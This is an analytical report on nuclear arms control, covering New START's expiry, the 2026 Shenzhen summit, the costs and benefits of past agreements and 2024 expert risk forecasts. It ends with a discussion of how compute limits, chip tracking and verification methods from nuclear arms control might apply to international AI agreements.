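Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

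The five recognised nuclear powers had made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. That earlier text also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

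There were two small signs at Shenzhen that China's position might be shifting. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump also told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up. If his account is accurate, China has at least hinted at terms it might accept. Cutting 2,000 warheads from the American military stockpile of about 3,700 would still leave it more than twice the size of China's. Trump called such a cut "a hard thing" to do.

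The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to Kommersant. But he said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer.

### How quickly the limits can be undone

Both countries kept large reserves of warheads under New START. Knox estimates how many of these each country could load onto the missiles and bombers it already has:

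| | Deployed | After full reloading | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bombers | 300 | 780 | Weeks |
| US submarines | 970 | 1,920 | About six months |
| US land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | Several years |
| US total | 1,670 | 3,500 | |
| Russian bombers | 200 | 586 | Weeks |
| Russian submarines | 640 | 992 | Months |
| Russian land-based missiles | 878 | 1,254 | Years |
| Russian total | 1,718 | 2,832 | |

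These are upper limits. The Federation of American Scientists thinks 400 to 500 extra warheads on American submarines is more realistic than 950, because a commander whose missiles all carry eight warheads cannot launch a small attack. Moving more bombs to bomber bases was also legal under New START's counting rule for bombers. The treaty's end therefore matters mainly for missiles. Reloading missiles would make more warheads ready to use without adding to the world total.

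Gottemoeller warned the Senate that Russia could quickly gain the advantage if the United States started adding warheads. But by Knox's figures, the United States could add about 1,430 warheads in the first six months and Russia about 740. Gottemoeller's warning is more plausible over a longer period, because Russia may be able to process thousands of warheads a year. The United States does not expect to meet its target of making 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030. Some analysts also think Russia has far more warheads in reserve than Knox's table lists.

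Once the reserves ran out, further growth would require new weapons. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that expanding to START I levels would cost the Pentagon a one-time $88 billion to $439 billion (Breaking Defense, 2020).

Some reductions are much harder to reverse than others. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty, and American power stations have used the fuel made from Russian weapons uranium. The United States and Russia can still build new missiles, and Russia has plenty of uranium left, but replacing what they gave up would take years and give the other side some warning.

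Other changes can be reversed, but only with some work. To comply with New START, the United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. Lewis and Stein think this is fairly reversible, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on converting the tubes back after 1 March 2026. Reopening all 56 would let the submarines carry more missiles but not more warheads, because the missiles in the remaining tubes can already carry more than the 1,920 warheads available.

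### Why some measures have lasted

The table compares the three treaties that ended with three measures that have survived.

| | In force | What a party could gain by leaving | Whether other countries change the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | A nationwide missile defence | Yes, mainly North Korea |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Missiles that threaten a whole region | Yes, China |
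| New START | 2011–2026 | More deployed warheads | Yes, China |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Since 1963 | Little, because underground tests were allowed | Not much |
| Hotline | Since 1963 | Nothing | No |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Since 1972 | Freedom to harass, at some risk to its own crews | No |

New technology helped to end the first three. Missile defence looked more practical in 2001 than in 1972, and New START did not cover some of Russia's newest weapons. But new technology also affected the measures that lasted. Satellite links and email improved the hotline, and computer simulation reduced the need for nuclear tests of any kind. New technology seems to threaten an agreement mainly when it makes the forbidden activity more attractive.

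The rise of a third nuclear power matters most when an agreement limits the number of weapons, because a limit that suits two rivals may seem too low once there are three. France and China tested weapons in the atmosphere long after the 1963 test ban, but neither superpower left the ban in response. The French and Chinese tests did not make American or Soviet atmospheric tests any more useful.

Domestic politics explains when the exits happened better than it explains why some agreements ended and others lasted. Republican presidents took the United States out of the ABM and INF treaties and the 2015 Iran deal, but Republicans had also negotiated both treaties. The hotline and the naval rules stayed out of most political fights because they never needed a Senate vote, but the test ban did need one and has lasted as long as the hotline.

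The disadvantages of staying in an agreement can also change. Russia accepted American inspectors for years, then decided during the war in Ukraine that they were too dangerous to admit. The naval rules don't require either side to admit inspectors. They also have an immediate benefit, since a captain who ignores them endangers his own ship. The benefit of a warhead limit is much harder to see, because it is the absence of weapons the other side might otherwise have built.

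An arrangement that is useful day to day can still break down. The United States and Russia had no high-level military dialogue from 2021 until February 2026, and China broke off nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan. Russia and China now both tie arms control to their wider disputes with the United States, whereas during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union more often kept the two separate.

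With only six cases, several explanations fit. The simplest is that agreements last while neither side badly wants what they forbid. The Outer Space Treaty may soon test this. It has banned nuclear weapons in orbit since 1967, but such weapons had little military appeal during that time. DiNanno says that Russia is now developing one to destroy satellites, and deploying it would violate the treaty.

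## What the effort cost and how much risk it removed

Nuclear arms control costs very little compared with nuclear weapons. A year of IAEA safeguards costs less than the world spends on nuclear forces in a day. The risk this spending removes is much harder to estimate, because it depends mostly on what share of the danger of war an agreement removes, which nobody can measure. The evidence of good value is strongest for the 1963 test ban and the Nunn-Lugar programme.

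### What governments spend

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, about $325 million a day. The United States accounted for $69.2 billion of that, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the total was 19% higher than in 2024 and the highest since the group began tracking it in 2020.

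American spending will probably rise further. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), current plans would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. That includes $309 billion to modernise missiles, submarines, bombers and their weapons, and $129 billion for possible overruns.

The international inspectors have far less money. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million (roughly $200 million) for nuclear verification in 2026, 39% of the agency's operating budget. Members froze that budget in cash terms, which is a cut after inflation. Some also pay late. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that €124.2 million of the contributions due for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid.

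The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the test-ban monitoring network, has a 2026 budget of $139.31 million (*The Organization*). Its members have frozen that budget, and the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, is worried about the upkeep of the monitoring stations.

Nunn-Lugar was the largest of these efforts. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* reports that it grew from $400 million a year to over $1 billion across three departments. Congress had allocated about $4 billion by 2001, according to Jasinski. The Obama administration's request for 2013 included $519.1 million for the Defense Department's part of the work, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two decades at $500 million a year would cost $10 billion. Assigning all of that to the 7,600 warheads the programme helped deactivate gives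 about $1.3 million per warhead, without counting anything else it achieved.

Treaty inspections and hotlines are harder to price because military agencies pay for them out of much larger budgets, but they probably cost little. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At an assumed $1 million per inspection, all 36 would have cost $36 million a year.

### Negotiating time and political concessions

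Some agreements took far longer to negotiate than others. The hotline took about six months from the American offer to the signing, and naval officers drafted most of the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions. START I took nine years, while New START took about one, partly because its negotiators could reuse much of START I.

Even the nine years of START I talks cost little money. If each side had kept 100 officials on them throughout, at $200,000 per official per year, the talks would have cost $360 million, about what the world now spends on nuclear weapons in 27 hours. Delay is a more serious problem, since both sides can keep deploying weapons while they talk.

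Winning over domestic opponents can cost much more than inspections. In 2010 the Obama administration planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and plants that maintain American warheads, partly to win Republican votes for New START. Congress would probably have approved some of that money anyway, but if even a tenth of it was due to the treaty, the concession cost $8.5 billion. Kennedy made a similar concession in 1963 when he promised vigorous underground testing.

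### Costs and results compared

The effects and the confidence ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence for each measure.

| Measure | Cost | Measurable output | Likely effect on probability of war | Likely effect on severity | Confidence in attribution | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits on missiles and warheads | Up to nine years of talks; inspections; concessions at home | 2,692 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty; caps on deployed warheads | Probably a small reduction, though limits that left out MIRVs may have done little | Small reduction | Medium for INF, low for most others | Months to years |
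| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Almost no negotiation | 17,000–25,000 tactical warheads withdrawn | Reduction, through fewer accidents and less unauthorised use | Small reduction | Medium | Easy at first, slow once warheads are gone |
| Nunn-Lugar | $4 billion by 2001, more later | 7,600 warheads deactivated; about 500 silos destroyed | Reduction, mainly through less risk of theft and loss of control | Small reduction | High in Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus; medium in Russia | Slow and expensive |
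| 1963 test ban | Five years of intermittent talks | No American, Soviet or British atmospheric tests since | Unclear | None in war, but fewer deaths from fallout in peacetime | Medium to high | Quick |
| Comprehensive test ban and its monitors | $139 million a year | All six North Korean tests detected | Small and indirect | Small | Low to medium | Quick |
| Hotlines | Small | Messages in at least 11 Cold War episodes | Unclear, perhaps a small reduction | Could help to stop a war | Low | Easy, but with little to gain |
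| Naval rules | Small; annual meetings | Fewer dangerous encounters | Small reduction | None | Medium | Easy, but risky for crews |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards | About $200 million a year for inspections | Inspections in most countries; few new nuclear states | Reduction, through fewer possible nuclear wars | Small reduction | Medium | Three months' notice |
| Export controls | Licensing staff and lost sales | Delay, perhaps one to three years for Pakistan | Small reduction | Small | Low to medium | Quick |
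| 2015 Iran deal | Two years of talks; sanctions relief | Time to make one weapon's worth of material rose from 2–3 months to about 12 | Probably a reduction while it lasted | None | High for the limits, low for any effect on war | Quick |

The test ban's main benefit was preventing deaths from fallout in peacetime. This is easier to establish than the main benefit of any other measure, because it does not require judging whether a war would otherwise have happened. Achieving it required the talks and Kennedy's concession.

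Nunn-Lugar cost more, but much of what it did is hard to undo. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have prevented more danger than either, since every additional nuclear state creates new ways for a war to start. But its inspection budget understates what that result cost. The result also depended partly on American promises to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which required large armed forces that the United States also kept for other reasons.

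### The 2024 forecasts

Researchers cannot observe how an agreement changes the chance of war, so some have asked informed people to estimate it. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the two surveys between March and August 2024.

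The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters, and 10% in a sample of 401 members of the American public. The experts disagreed a lot, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

Respondents also estimated how much each of six policies would reduce the risk. They had to count only the policy's own effects and ignore what its adoption might reveal about relations between governments. That instruction addresses the problem that states sign agreements when relations are already improving, though people may find it hard to follow. The table shows the median answers and the chance that governments would decide on each policy within about three years.

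| Policy | Reduction in risk, experts | Reduction in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Every nuclear-armed state reviews its risks of accidental or mistaken use | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| The five recognised nuclear powers limit risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
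| All nuclear-armed states ratify the comprehensive test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| The US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not asked | Not asked |

A smaller group of 25 experts considered a successor to New START. Their median estimate was that it would reduce the risk by 20%, and they gave it a 20% chance of adoption. Most respondents thought that an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first would make no difference.

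The most popular policy, the crisis network, has some of the weakest historical evidence behind it. Participants often cited the Cuban Missile Crisis, but that episode shows the danger of slow messages more than the value of another channel today. Some respondents doubted that every state would use the network, since some states have left existing hotlines unused.

Williams and colleagues point out that forecasters earn good records mostly on questions that resolve within six months, so those records are weaker evidence of skill at forecasting two decades ahead. Few respondents came from Russia, China or the Koreas. The list of policies also leaned towards restraint, although some experts think larger arsenals would deter war better. Experts with longer careers expected less from the policies than their younger colleagues did.

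The forecasts also predate the strikes on Iran and the end of New START. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar announcement, describes an article that reports the same two medians and appears to use the same survey rather than a new one. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study on a different question, how likely a particular crisis is to turn nuclear. It cites an exercise from March 2022 in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

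### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation can show which assumptions matter most. Take a set of measures that costs $1 billion a year. That would pay for IAEA verification, test-ban monitoring and threat reduction at the Defense Department's 2013 level, with about $140 million left for treaty inspections, hotlines and diplomats. The number of lives it saves in an average year is:

*lives saved = p × r × D*

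Here *p* is the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people, *r* is the share of that chance that the measures remove, and *D* is the number of deaths in such a war. The formula leaves out smaller wars, deaths from testing and any effect the measures have on how severe a war would be.

| Illustrative assumptions | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a large war (*p*) | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |
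| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| Deaths in the war (*D*) | 20 million | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Lives saved per year | 10 | 10,000 | 2 million |
| Cost per life saved | $100 million | $100,000 | $500 |

The low and middle values of *p* come from spreading the superforecasters' and experts' medians over the years to 2045. For comparison, Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that a team of forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. The high value is close to an average of several estimates in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*. That average covers nuclear wars of any size, so it is probably too high for a large one.

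The result depends most on *r*, the share of the risk removed. Starting from the middle case, changing *r* alone moves the result between 500 and 100,000 lives saved a year, compared with 2,000 to 40,000 for *p* and 1,000 to 50,000 for *D*. The estimates of *r* also have the least evidence behind them. The 20% is the experts' median for a successor to New START, and the other two values are guesses. If the measures made war 2% more likely, the middle case would become a loss of 10,000 lives a year.

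We can also start from a programme's cost and calculate how much risk it must remove to be worthwhile. American regulators often value preventing one death at about $10 million, so a $1 billion programme would have to save 100 lives a year. It would need to remove only 0.02% of the risk with the middle values for *p* and *D*, or 1% with the low values.

Supporters of nuclear weapons can use the same arithmetic that seems to make a very strong case for arms control. By this standard, spending $95 billion a year on American nuclear forces is worthwhile if they prevent 9,500 expected deaths a year, about 2% of the expected toll in the middle case. When a war could kill hundreds of millions of people, almost any measure that helps at all looks worth its cost. The important questions are whether a measure lowers or raises the risk, and whether the same money would do more elsewhere.

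Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of the possible benefit may come from averting wars far larger than their threshold. This example therefore shows only how the assumptions combine. It also estimates average value, so the next $1 billion might do much less than the first, or more where frozen budgets have left inspectors short of money.

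### Private efforts before 1963 and 1991

Private donors spend very little on nuclear risk. Founders Pledge put the total at about $30 million a year in 2023, after the MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest funder, decided to leave. The United States will spend that much on its nuclear forces in less than three hours. Founders Pledge separately estimated that donors give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial talks between rival powers that involve Americans.

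Supporters of this work argue that small sums can influence large government decisions. They often cite Pugwash, a series of conferences that began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In September 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested putting sealed, automatic seismometers on Soviet territory so that fewer inspectors would be needed. Khrushchev included automatic stations in an offer to Kennedy that December.

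The timing suggests that the scientists influenced the talks, but not that they produced the treaty. The seismometers were meant to help verify a ban on underground tests, but the 1963 treaty didn't ban those tests. Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to attend, so they may have been trying out an idea that officials already liked. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave both leaders a much stronger reason to reach a deal.

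In another private effort, the American environmental group NRDC arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986 to install seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. This showed that Moscow would admit foreign monitors, a year before the INF Treaty provided for official inspections. But Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet tests and wanted the United States to do the same, so he had his own reasons to allow the monitoring.

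The evidence of private influence is stronger for Nunn-Lugar. In 1991 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, supported a Harvard team that studied what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. One of the team's leaders, the physicist Ashton Carter, briefed Senators Nunn and Lugar in November, which gave them a detailed account of the danger when they needed to persuade their colleagues. Congress passed their proposal later that month.

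Congress might have acted without the study. The failed coup in August had already alarmed many politicians, and Nunn had tried to pass a broader package of Soviet aid earlier that autumn. The study probably had more effect on the law's timing and content than on whether it passed. Even so, it could have been worth much more than it cost. If it raised the chance of the first $400 million by one percentage point, it added $4 million in expected government spending, though the value of that spending depends on what the programme achieved.

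Funders disagree about their influence. Matthew Gentzel of Longview Philanthropy, in a review published with the Founders Pledge guide, cites Nunn-Lugar as an example of how donors can bring about "extremely cost-effective" risk reduction. Longview funds nuclear work, so it has an interest in that conclusion. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes a more sceptical funder, MacArthur vice president Mitchel Wallerstein, who said in 2001 that many analysts of the end of the Cold War thought "private support probably did not have a major impact". Such doubts may have helped to drive donors away. Wallerstein counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and 25 a decade later.

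### Averted wars, selected successes and possible harm

Nobody can count the wars that arms control prevented, or those that supporters of nuclear deterrence credit it with preventing. Researchers can check the steps that are supposed to help prevent war, such as whether inspectors found hidden plutonium or ships stopped colliding. Some questions in the 2024 survey concern events before 2030, so the outcomes will show which respondents judged related risks well.

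Selection is a bigger problem for the private efforts, because people remember Pugwash and the Harvard study for the important events that followed and forget the meetings that led nowhere. A fairer test would count every grant. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) reports over 600 nuclear grants since 1983, worth more than $160 million. If only three of those grants mattered as much as supporters think the 1991 work did, each success cost about $53 million. That is far less than the $4 billion Congress had allocated by 2001, but much more than the price of one successful study.

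Donors could collect better evidence. The new consortium of foundations that Carnegie leads received nearly 500 applications in its first round and gave 12 projects a total of $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). If it followed both the projects it funded and those that narrowly missed out, it could learn whether its money changed what researchers did and whether officials used their work, though not whether either group made war less likely.

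Some arms control may also have increased the danger. SALT I limited launchers while both sides added MIRVs (multiple warheads on a single missile), which can make it more advantageous to strike first. Founders Pledge warns that countries with smaller arsenals might aim more of their weapons at cities. In the 2024 survey, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought ending the president's sole authority to order a launch would raise the risk, because it could slow a response and weaken deterrence.

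This objection is more serious for some measures than for others. No respondent in the main analysis thought a crisis network or safety reviews would raise the risk. Naval rules and safety reviews leave each side able to retaliate, so they have few obvious ways to cause harm. Deep cuts in warheads could do more good, but they need stronger evidence because they could also make forces easier to destroy.

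## Which nuclear controls could work for AI

Hotlines and accident rules would be the easiest nuclear controls to copy for AI, because they need almost no inspection. Controlling the supply of advanced chips is also promising, since only a few companies can make them. Limiting how developers use those chips would be much harder. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show a rival what thousands of chips have been computing, and better software keeps reducing the number of chips a dangerous system would need.

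Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. These calculations adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

| Nuclear control | What an AI version would cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on missiles and warheads | The size of training runs or of groups of chips | Better algorithms achieve more within the same limit |
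| Safeguards and export controls | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Small groups of chips are easy to hide, and weights are easy to copy |
| Test bans | Training or research above a set level | No signal is as clear as an explosion |
| Hotlines and accident rules | Messages about AI incidents | Governments may not report or reply |

### Two questions about a technology

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed that whether states manage to limit a technology depends partly on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the uses look alike, states need closer monitoring. If the technology is widely used, close monitoring exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement, which makes it harder to have both transparency and security.

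Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies by these questions. The table shows where some of them fall.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles: limits and inspections | Warships and aircraft: limits with little or no inspection |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Production of fissile material: close inspection | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and AI: almost no agreements |

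Nuclear weapons therefore fall into two of the categories. A missile silo looks nothing like a civilian launch pad, so satellites could check compliance with SALT I. An enrichment plant looks much the same whether it makes reactor fuel or bomb material, but it does little else, so a country can admit inspectors without revealing much about the rest of its armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail for AI, as it did for anti-satellite weapons. In talks on those weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. Military AI software is likely to cause the same kind of dispute, and inspectors who examined it might learn about other weapons and commercial products.

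This forecast is convincing for AI in general but too pessimistic for the largest training runs. An agreement could forbid every run above a certain size, civilian or military, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. Few organisations own enough chips for such runs. Large-scale training therefore partly resembles uranium enrichment, which is hard to judge from outside but happens at a limited number of sites. The main difference is that the data centres also serve ordinary customers and armed forces, and inspectors would have to avoid seeing their data.

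### What an AI limit would count

A data centre, like a missile base, is large, fixed and visible from space, and inspectors can count and tag the chips inside as they can missiles. The calculations, like warheads, matter most and are the hardest to see. New START inspectors could count a missile's warheads in one visit, but checking a training run means reconstructing weeks or months of work.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes two quantities a treaty could limit: the total number of calculations in a training run, which roughly indicates what the model can do, or the speed of a group of connected chips. Inspectors can work out the speed by counting the chips, but the speed shows only what the owner could train. Checking the total requires records of the whole run.

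The choice of ceiling determines how small a group of chips inspectors must be able to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four draft agreements that would ban training runs above ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice:

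*training time in seconds = total calculations ÷ (number of chips × 0.4 × 10¹⁵)*

A training run of 10²⁵ calculations takes 29 days on 10,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ takes just as long on 1,000. A lower limit on calculations per run would cover a larger number of dangerous models, but inspectors would have to find much smaller sites to enforce it.

A ceiling on the calculations used to train a model could fail as SALT I did, which froze launchers while the number of warheads grew. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways around such a ceiling. A developer can train an existing model a little further, teach a new model with the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), enlarge a model after its initial training, or use more compute each time the model runs. Each method improves the model while keeping the training run that is measured below the ceiling.

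Better algorithms have the same effect, so the ceiling would have to fall over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Governments may be slow to agree to this. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that controls trade in arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the group's export lists. An AI agreement could let a majority of members change the ceiling, but the leading AI powers might not accept being outvoted.

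### Checking what the chips do

Baker reviewed the nuclear record in 2023 to learn whether states could verify an AI agreement, and reached a hopeful but conditional answer. Mechanisms built into chips, such as a log that reveals tampering, could let inspectors check how a developer had trained a large model. Baker expected critics to object that inspections would expose secrets, cost too much and lack legal precedent.

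Nuclear negotiators overcame comparable objections. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, which is probably more sensitive information than the location of a data centre. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors and spread to other facilities as governments got used to them. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large-scale AI training would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

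Baker's argument depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would then be ones that nuclear arms control has already managed. But developing those methods is a large part of the problem. The nuclear record shows that states will sometimes let inspectors near their secrets, but it doesn't show whether engineers can build a log that a hostile government cannot fake.

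Later work has tried to fill that gap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks on activities that use thousands of chips for several months:

- Security features inside the chips record what they do.
- Devices on the network intercept the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors measure electricity use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work to see whether it accounts for the total.
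- Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

Baker and colleagues think that each of the six layers could verify an agreement on its own if states built it fully. If each layer missed half of all violations and failed independently of the others, only 1.6% of violations would escape all six (0.5⁶). In practice, some layers would fail together. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

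The three layers that rely on people are the closest to being ready. They have some precedent, since defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme even though the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms supports this caution. Inspectors could visit data centres now, and cloud companies already keep records of how many chips each customer uses. But the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as counting calculations on the chip or proving how a developer trained a model, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If work had begun in April 2026,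 when the survey appeared, they would reach that point between late 2031 and early 2034.

Until then, the most dependable check may be to switch chips off, because confirming that a chip has no power is much easier than confirming what it is calculating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this wherever inspectors could not be confident that the owner was obeying the rules. But switching off chips would also shut down useful services, a much greater loss than retiring a missile that had no civilian use.

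### Chips compared with fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to fissile material. Developers need large numbers of them to train a leading model, and they come from far fewer places than uranium does. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record almost every new chip.

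Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in a factory's pipes, because each one is a separate object and can have its own number. A chip could help to prove its location by replying to a coded question from an inspector's computer, which would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such computers around the world would cost less than $1 million over several years.

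The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could trace most of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden groups of 10,000, although many of the missing chips may belong to small companies.

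How hard a hidden site is to find depends heavily on its size. The table gives estimates for sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. The data centre counts come from a 2023 study and are probably too low now.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335–1,325 |
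| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or hotel | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Little or none; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips, but detection becomes much harder below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of buildings, because a developer could spread a forbidden training run across several existing, normal-looking data centres.

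Inspections that cover only declared AI chips would miss hidden ones, just as nuclear safeguards in Iraq before 1991 missed a secret weapons program. IAEA inspectors now look for uranium particles that can reveal undeclared nuclear work. Chips leave no such traces, so AI inspectors would depend more on factory records, informants and spies.

### Latent capability in AI

The IAEA's measure of a bomb's worth of uranium stays fixed, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. If that number halved every year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in a little over three years and 100 in less than seven. A country could go from having too few chips to having more than enough without acquiring any more, and export controls would not detect this latent capability.

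Research on algorithms is also hard to restrict. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas were useful.

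Domestic chip-making would create another kind of latent capability, much as a civilian enrichment plant does. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips today, because it would be too large and complex. But a country outside an agreement could build one openly. Chip-making could become easier too, as Kemp's history of the centrifuge suggests, since ordinary manufacturing eventually became good enough for many countries to make centrifuges. Ansari also expects chip-making to become less concentrated, possibly before the new verification hardware is ready.

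The quickest way to acquire an AI model is to copy its weights. Khan's stolen drawings saved Pakistan time, but its engineers still had to build and run thousands of delicate centrifuges. A stolen model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Controls on new chips would do little to stop a thief who already had enough to run the model. Developers would have to protect the weights from theft, as governments protect bomb material. Unlike stolen material, though, a copied file stays in place, so its owner may not notice the theft.

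### How compute growth shortens the life of a limit

Even a well-verified pause in AI development could become harder to maintain if the world kept making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their best AI systems while their stocks of compute continue to grow. The gap between their systems stays the same, but a country that secretly resumed work would have more compute than when the pause began, so it would catch up sooner and leave its rival less time to react.

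In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind and compute doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. After 12 months of pause it needs 8.6, and after 24 months only 5.7. Monitoring must detect the violation within that time:

*chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mw)*

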